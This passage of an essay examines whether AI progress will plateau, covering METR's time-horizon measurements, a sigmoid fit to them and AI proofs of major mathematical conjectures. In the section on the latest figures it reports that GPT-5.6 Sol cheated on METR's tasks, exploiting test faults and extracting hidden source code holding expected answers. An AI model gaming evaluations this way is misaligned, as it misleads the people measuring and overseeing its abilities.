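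METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but outsiders cannot properly check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

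Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. This finding deserves less weight because METR's trial of early 2025 showed that such impressions can be very wrong.

METR's measurements of public models show no sign of a plateau either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded later in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The difficulty of measuring them could hide a slowdown as easily as further progress.

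### How often a new method can come to the rescue

Each time sceptics have identified a limit since 2022, developers have still had something else to improve. This does not show that they always will, because the record is short and people more readily remember the methods that worked than those that failed. Nobody can test the prediction that someone will find another method unless it also includes a date.

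The newer methods also have limits. A developer that uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining can increase the reinforcement learning compute tenfold twice before the two are equal. A third tenfold increase would make total training compute more than five times as large. A method can therefore improve very quickly while it uses little compute, but much more slowly once it takes up a large share of the total. The same applies to test-time compute, since a customer who will wait a minute for an answer may not wait a day.

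Reinforcement learning also requires checking answers, which is quick for code but may take a year for a business strategy. If developers cannot find good substitutes for slow checks, models could keep improving at programming while barely improving at management.

The case for continued progress therefore has to rest on measurements. In late 2024, o1 was a good answer to the reports about Orion because anyone could already test it. Someone who dismisses the next warning should be able to point to a similar result. If the best new models went two years without doing anything on fresh and varied tasks that their predecessors could not, the errors in earlier warnings would be a poor reason to ignore that lack of progress.

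### Whether human-level AI needs a new paradigm

Many leading researchers believe that today's methods will never produce human-level AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said before he left Meta in 2025 that the field would not get there "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Some who agree with him think the models' structure prevents them from representing the world as people do, and others blame how developers train them. Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and says the field is now back in an age of research, with much bigger computers. Several of these sceptics have left the large AI companies to look for alternatives.

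Their view is common. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academic researchers, for a report it published in March 2025, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. In January 2026, Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* described LeCun's position as more or less the consensus, though it added that language models were clearly here to stay.

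None of this implies that progress will stop. An engineer in 1920 could have correctly said that propeller aircraft would never reach space, yet their speed record more than doubled by 1939. LeCun could be right that language models will never match people, even if the models improve for another ten years and take over a good deal of office work. The survey question was about AGI, so the 76% figure is not the share of researchers who expect a plateau. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

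Sceptics often add that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm, meaning a basic method as different from today's as language models were from earlier methods. Scott Alexander disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He dates the transformer, the design behind language models, to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010. He applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as much longer as it has lasted so far. By that rule, the next advance as large as the transformer should come in about nine years, and the next as large as deep learning in about sixteen.

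Those are median estimates, and the advance could come sooner. In one standard version of Lindy's law, something that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting t more. Its chance of lasting another T/3 years is therefore 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it ends within that time. T/3 is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should put about a 25% chance on someone developing it within three to five years.

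He also expects a new method to spread faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time building larger models. They now have the computers, so a company could train a very large model on a new design almost as soon as it trusted the design. The number of AI researchers has also grown enormously, which he thinks should more than make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

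Alexander's argument counts against the assumption that a new paradigm must be many decades away, but his 25% is less secure because it depends on which past discovery he uses for comparison. He lists the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, under 1967. If AGI needs an advance as basic as that, the same rule puts the 25% mark about 20 years away. Alexander considers this unlikely because the brain is a neural network, so he expects AGI to still use neural networks.

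LeCun and Marcus think the transformer was a large advance that will not lead to AGI, and the same could be true of the next paradigm. If the next advance of that size has an even chance of being enough, the probability of having the right method within three to five years falls from 25% to about 12%. That is still too high to support the claim that AGI is safely far off.

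## A levelling-off curve fitted to AI capability data

Most of the plateau predictions described so far were based on a cause, such as a shortage of text or the cost of computing. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania looked for a plateau in the capability data instead. They showed that a sigmoid could fit METR's time horizons, the best-known measurements of AI capability. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling. METR fits the same data with an exponential curve, which doubles at a fixed interval and has no ceiling.

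### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours; models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From the results, METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

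p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its estimate for the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Together, these estimates imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

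These are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and the latest figures

METR reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and estimated the doubling time again (METR, 2026). The new estimate for the whole period was similar, at 196 days, or between six and seven months. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, with a 95% range of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, which changed the estimate for models since 2023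 to about 129 days.

Here are METR's estimates for some leading models. The first four come from the January revision.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
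| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

The ranges have become so wide because METR has too few long tasks. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

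The next measurement, of GPT-5.6 Sol, is even less certain because the model cheated. METR (2026) detected it exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

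### The sigmoid fit of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's original estimates for 15 models that had been among the best when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve, the standard form of sigmoid:

h(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the release date, L is the ceiling and k sets how fast the curve rises. The date m is the inflection point, when the curve is halfway to its ceiling and stops getting steeper. METR's researchers fitted a sigmoid in their original paper and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues included the newer models, and their best fit put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

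The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid, as the paper acknowledges, because the sigmoid has an extra parameter and was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's curve was fitted to minimise proportional errors. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models have the most influence on the fit. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of six seconds instead of 5.4 minutes would add only 28 to the sum of squared errors, but missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% would add about 300.

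The paper's second model offers a reason for a plateau. It splits a model's horizon into base ability, which comes from pretraining and other training that does not teach reasoning, and the gain from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a separate sigmoid, and reasoning counts as zero for models that lack it. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. Because the parts multiply, one part can keep the total rising after the other has levelled off. If base ability levels off at 30 minutes and reasoning then multiplies the horizon by six, the total still rises to three hours. Someone who saw only the total might mistake this for one steady trend.

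In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning would restart growth, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether one is likely.

They mostly state their conclusion cautiously. They write that "it is plausible that AI capabilities may plateau soon", call continued exponential growth plausible too, and offer "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". The abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

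### What later models scored

The single sigmoid's ceiling is not given in the paper's text but can be estimated. METR's original scores were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, which puts its ceiling near 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

METR had already published a higher score, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the paper's date. The estimate did not rule out the ceiling, because its range ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at 12 hours.

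METR's January revision had raised GPT-5's score by 55%, so a fair comparison should raise the ceiling as well, to about 5.2 hours. The single sigmoid still failed almost at once, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that ceiling and even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, is slightly above it.

Scott Alexander criticised this paper in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He put it first in a list of forecasters' mistaken predictions of sigmoids, and showed that the next model landed far above the curve. He was right about the curve, but he wrote that the team had predicted the "likely future trajectory", when they had called a plateau only plausible.

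The combined model is harder to judge. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 was above METR's earlier trend line. It was therefore also above the combined curve, which was still following that line. But the combined model's main prediction was that growth would slow after mid-2026, by which time METR's original tasks could no longer measure the best models. The 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol could be the start of a plateau or a result of how METR scored cheating.

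Later evidence counts against a plateau. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Base ability does not seem to have levelled off either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs without writing out any reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The figure is rough, because their tasks differ from METR's and were nearly too easy for Astra, but it still indicates a large improvement in base ability.

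### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The failure of one sigmoid does not show that there is no ceiling. Long before the inflection point, the exponential term in the logistic formula is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the curve is approximately

h(t) ≈ L·exp(−km) × exp(kt)

The ceiling L and the inflection date m now appear only in the product L·exp(−km). We can estimate that product and the speed k from early data, but not L and m separately, because a high ceiling with a late inflection point can give the same product as a low ceiling with an early one.

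Suppose a horizon starts at one minute and doubles every four months. A curve with a ceiling of 10 hours reaches its inflection point after about 37 months, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours reaches it after about 63 months. The last column shows an exponential with no ceiling.

| Months | Ceiling of 10 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 minute | 1.0 minute | 1.0 minute |
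| 8 | 4.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| 16 | 15.6 minutes | 16.0 minutes | 16.0 minutes |
| 24 | 58 minutes | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 32 | 3.0 hours | 4.2 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 40 | 6.3 hours | 16.8 hours | 17.1 hours |
| 48 | 8.7 hours | 64 hours | 68 hours |

After two years the first two curves differ by only about 10%, although one ceiling is a hundred times higher than the other. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour, with a range from roughly half that to nearly double it. Errors of that size would easily hide a 10% difference. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve: with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes can produce very different ceilings.

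The bend in Ge and colleagues' curve depended on a few very uncertain numbers. Only three of their 15 models came out after 6 June 2025, and METR's ranges for those three were 48 to 235 minutes, 68 to 281 and 81 to 411. This weakens a reply they could make, that their data were not all from the left side because the curve had already passed its inflection point.

### The exponential does not prove itself either

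METR's exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons in its original data. This fit shows that growth has been exponential so far, but not how long that will last, because a curve that levels off can look almost the same at first. In the table above, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is only 6% below the exponential after four years.

Neither an exponential nor a single logistic curve describes the whole period well, because METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. An exponential has a constant doubling time. The shortening is a bigger problem for a logistic curve, because its proportional growth rate, k(1 − h/L), falls as h rises, so its doubling time can only lengthen.

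Extrapolations depend heavily on the period chosen. In a year, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to 44 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 83 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 206 hours if it doubled every 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

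Part of the acceleration may come from the unit of measurement, which is the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of that time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, which would have made progress look unusually fast. Their later gains were on the harder stretch, so this effect cannot explain them.

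*How to game the METR plot* makes a stronger objection that the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart follows almost automatically from the way METR fits its success curves. Solving one more long task can greatly increase a model's fitted horizon. That is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, especially where there are few tasks, but it does not explain why each generation of models keeps solving tasks that the last one failed.

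Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing scale can show whether AI is improving exponentially. That would require units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows exponentially in hours but linearly in doublings, and a score on a fixed test levels off near 100%. This objection weakens the plateau claim less, because if models stopped improving, the line would be flat in any units, provided that the test still had tasks too hard for them.

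### Criticisms of time horizons and METR's replies

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's horizon is about 16 hours at 50% success but only about four at 80%. If the curve for GPT-5 held at higher success rates, its horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. METR replies that the 80% trend has grown at a very similar rate, and that measuring 99% would require many more very short tasks, with almost no faulty ones among them. This reply addresses growth, but a firm that needs 99% success for AI to be useful still cannot tell from the chart when it will get it.

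Marcus also points out that the chart covers only software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about once every 20 months. METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, though with so few years of data a sigmoid could look exponential in those fields too.

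The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a program scores them, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. METR had itself listed most of these differences from real work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when it judged their work as a whole. It says its times are closer to a new hire's or freelancer's than to those of someone who knows the project, so they probably overstate how long an experienced employee would take.

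If real work made every horizon ten times shorter, the trend would keep its shape but be delayed by a little over three doublings, or about 14 months at the recent rate. The delay would matter more if it kept growing, and Naam reports that it does. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google, 41 times shorter than benchmarks suggest, and 16 minutes at OpenAI, 33 times shorter.

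OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. A horizon that doubles every seven months or faster would produce roughly this result, although the data cover a single company over a short period.

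METR's November update tried to address the shortage of tasks that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the change and said these failures did not surprise him. Both tasks are hard to check automatically, and reinforcement learning helps least with tasks of that kind.

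## Research mathematics as a predicted limit

Unlike the tasks that models failed in METR's November update, research mathematics produces proofs that a computer can check step by step. Yet many people expected AI to stall there. A common reason was the belief that a language model can only recombine what people already know, a version of the pattern-matching charge that Mounk describes. If building on earlier ideas counts as recombination, no discovery could refute this belief, since human mathematicians do this too. But the belief is testable if it means that AI cannot answer questions that experts have failed to answer for decades, because nothing it has read contains the answers.

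### When people expected AI to solve famous problems

The best-known questions of this kind are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like these was about 2054.

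The date is only a rough guide to what the field believed. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for automating every occupation it was 2098. It is also odd that the 2042 date falls 12 years before the date for solving a famous problem. Both dates could be right, since the problem might be too hard even for superhuman mathematicians, but respondents had probably not thought about the questions together.

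Other forecasts predicted earlier dates, but these were still too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the median expert in a panel of 339 gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* called the resolution of major conjectures "a distant prospect". In October 2026, Terence Tao, whom many consider the world's best mathematician, suggested that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

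A few people expected much faster progress. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy reasoned that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so they should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took this as a joke because it rested on two data points, but that it now looks conservative. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with predicting the breakthroughs in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

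### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. But AI had made only small contributions to research mathematics by 2025. Mathematicians tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems, and it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any single result with a few months' work.

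The first major result of 2026 was on a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946: for a given number of points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four partners one unit away. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, each has 12, because a point three steps across and four steps up is also one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). Even finer grids give more partners per point, but the number rises very slowly as points are added. Erdős conjectured that no other pattern would do much better.

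In May, an internal OpenAI model used ideas from advanced number theory to find less symmetric patterns with far more pairs, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and that people adapted its main technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

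The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas that move every point to a new position using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the formula that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) slides points sideways without changing any area, and the formula (x − y², y) moves them back. The conjecture was that if such a formula multiplies all areas, or volumes in three dimensions, by the same nonzero amount, another formula of the same kind can undo it.

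On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's Fable model had found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the next morning. Checking it takes only some algebra, because a formula that passes the volume test but sends two different points to the same place cannot be undone. Finding it was far harder, and Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

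The first Millennium problem solved by AI was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow, pushed only by smooth forces, can develop a point where the equations break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a model had proved it can, after thousands of agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing with AI, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, people contributed more to OpenAI's solution than the 88 hours suggest.

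OpenAI's next release is better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

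Later that month, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had treated as true. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle made up of yes-or-no choices and conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any set of choices meets every condition. Trying every set takes twice as long for each extra choice. Better methods reduced that factor of two, but the hypothesis was that the time must still grow exponentially in the worst case.

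In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on 26 October, with a machine-checked proof, and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also had a refutation, and said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

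### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any point. Up to one million, it gives about 78,630, and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis holds, the error for a number x never exceeds roughly √x × ln(x) / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. At one million, that limit is about 550.

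In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude had made progress on a related question, which is how many of those zeros can be proved to lie on the line. Mathematicians had proved it for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. That was a reasonable reading of the result, but it turned out to be a poor basis for predicting the next three months.

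On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Nobody could read all of it, so *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) set out four checks, and the proof passed them all.

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
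- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the argument. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The first and third checks guard against a valid proof of the wrong statement, which Lean would also accept. Together, the four checks make a mistake very unlikely. They do not make the proof easy to understand, and Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all of it.

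Alpöge still did a good deal to guide Claude. He chose the line of attack and brought in an idea from a simpler case, though by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, notes that Alpöge has been unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, but cannot tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to access to better models and more computing.

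Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. Cancellations between the plus and minus signs let a computer find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The permanent has only plus signs, and the new proofs show that no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication exists for it as tables grow.

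### Recombination and new ideas

These results refute the claim that AI cannot answer questions that have stumped experts for decades. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is especially hard to explain as imitation, because so much published work assumed the hypothesis. A model that only repeated the common view would have tried to prove it. Alpöge may have supplied crucial ideas for the Riemann proof, but nobody could have supplied such ideas in advance for hundreds of problems that the model received with a single prompt.

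Whether AI had new ideas is a harder question, and the answer differs from proof to proof. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than Riemann's own. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The proof recombined known ideas, yet it solved a problem that Keating had not expected anyone to solve in his lifetime. Being able only to recombine known ideas is therefore a much less severe limit than sceptics assumed.

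The Riemann proof seems to go further. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure that solving it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. At first glance, Keating thought the ideas in the proof were completely different from the familiar ones in the October result. But Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. By Tao's standard, the proof probably counts as at least a new connection. Mathematicians will need to extract a readable version before they can say how much of it is a new type of mathematics, and how much of that came from Claude.

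People also chose most of the problems. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) argues that it is easy to pose a question but hard to find one worth answering. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, wrote in September that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding. AI could be superhuman at proving theorems and still be poor at deciding which theorems matter. Anyone who now calls this the real limit should say what would count as AI posing a good question, since the limit many people named earlier lasted less than two years.

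### Why mathematics suits AI

In training, a checker such as Lean provides the clear signal that reinforcement learning needs. Tao had earlier told Epoch AI that models were bad at learning from a failed approach, partly because mathematicians publish their best proofs and not their failures. A model that makes its own attempts and learns which ones fail does not depend on published failures.

The checker also helps when a trained model searches for a proof. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 tries. In 5,000 tries it has a 99% chance of finding at least one, and a perfect checker will pick it out. But if the checker also accepts 1% of wrong proofs, it will let through about 50 of them along with about five correct ones, so only about one accepted proof in 11 is right. In a field where experts cannot reliably recognise a good answer, extra attempts may just add convincing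 mistakes.

Checking each step also makes very long arguments possible. The Riemann proof is spread over 175,187 files. If each had a 99.99% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance of all being right would be about one in 40 million. In May, an agent described in The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) used this method to solve nine open Erdős problems. A language model proposed steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The model could still hallucinate, but its false steps did not reach the final proofs.

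Mathematics has the further advantage that attempts require only computing, so a model can try a thousand proofs in parallel. A company cannot try a thousand strategies on the same customers and keep the best.

### How far the ability carries over

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. According to Understanding AI, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because a program can't test a wedding plan. If both are right, the results in mathematics are good evidence about AI's abilities in programming and chip design, but much weaker evidence about its abilities in management or law.

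The results are also weak evidence about reliability. OpenAI's model failed to make progress on about 91% of its problems, but this hardly mattered because people could ignore the failures and keep the successes. By contrast, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people. In one question, the model has to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

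The researchers, who work at Google, wrote new questions that each tested one simple skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to think that the question was easy to explain, that people could answer it without expertise, and that a model's failure would be shocking. The researchers expanded the questions into families of four close variants, which gave 544 questions in the final test.

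The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. So the models could usually answer correctly, but did not always do so. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text.

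Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had got wrong, so the test overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They also required only that most people could solve a question, and people would probably not score 100% for consistency either. But a failure in one family out of seven is still a serious problem for a firm that wants to leave a task entirely to AI. This jaggedness is a good reason not to infer general competence from success in mathematics.

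Yet Michael Dickens's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) argues that the simplest extrapolation is that AI will learn to do things it now does badly. Dickens criticises people who expect AI to keep improving at programming and mathematics but never to learn strategic planning or physical work. In 2021 AI could write only short pieces of code and could not reliably do arithmetic, and most of its impressive abilities today are in fields where it was nearly useless five years ago. Dickens does not claim to know which skills will come next, but he would not be surprised if robots were better electricians than the best humans by 2029.

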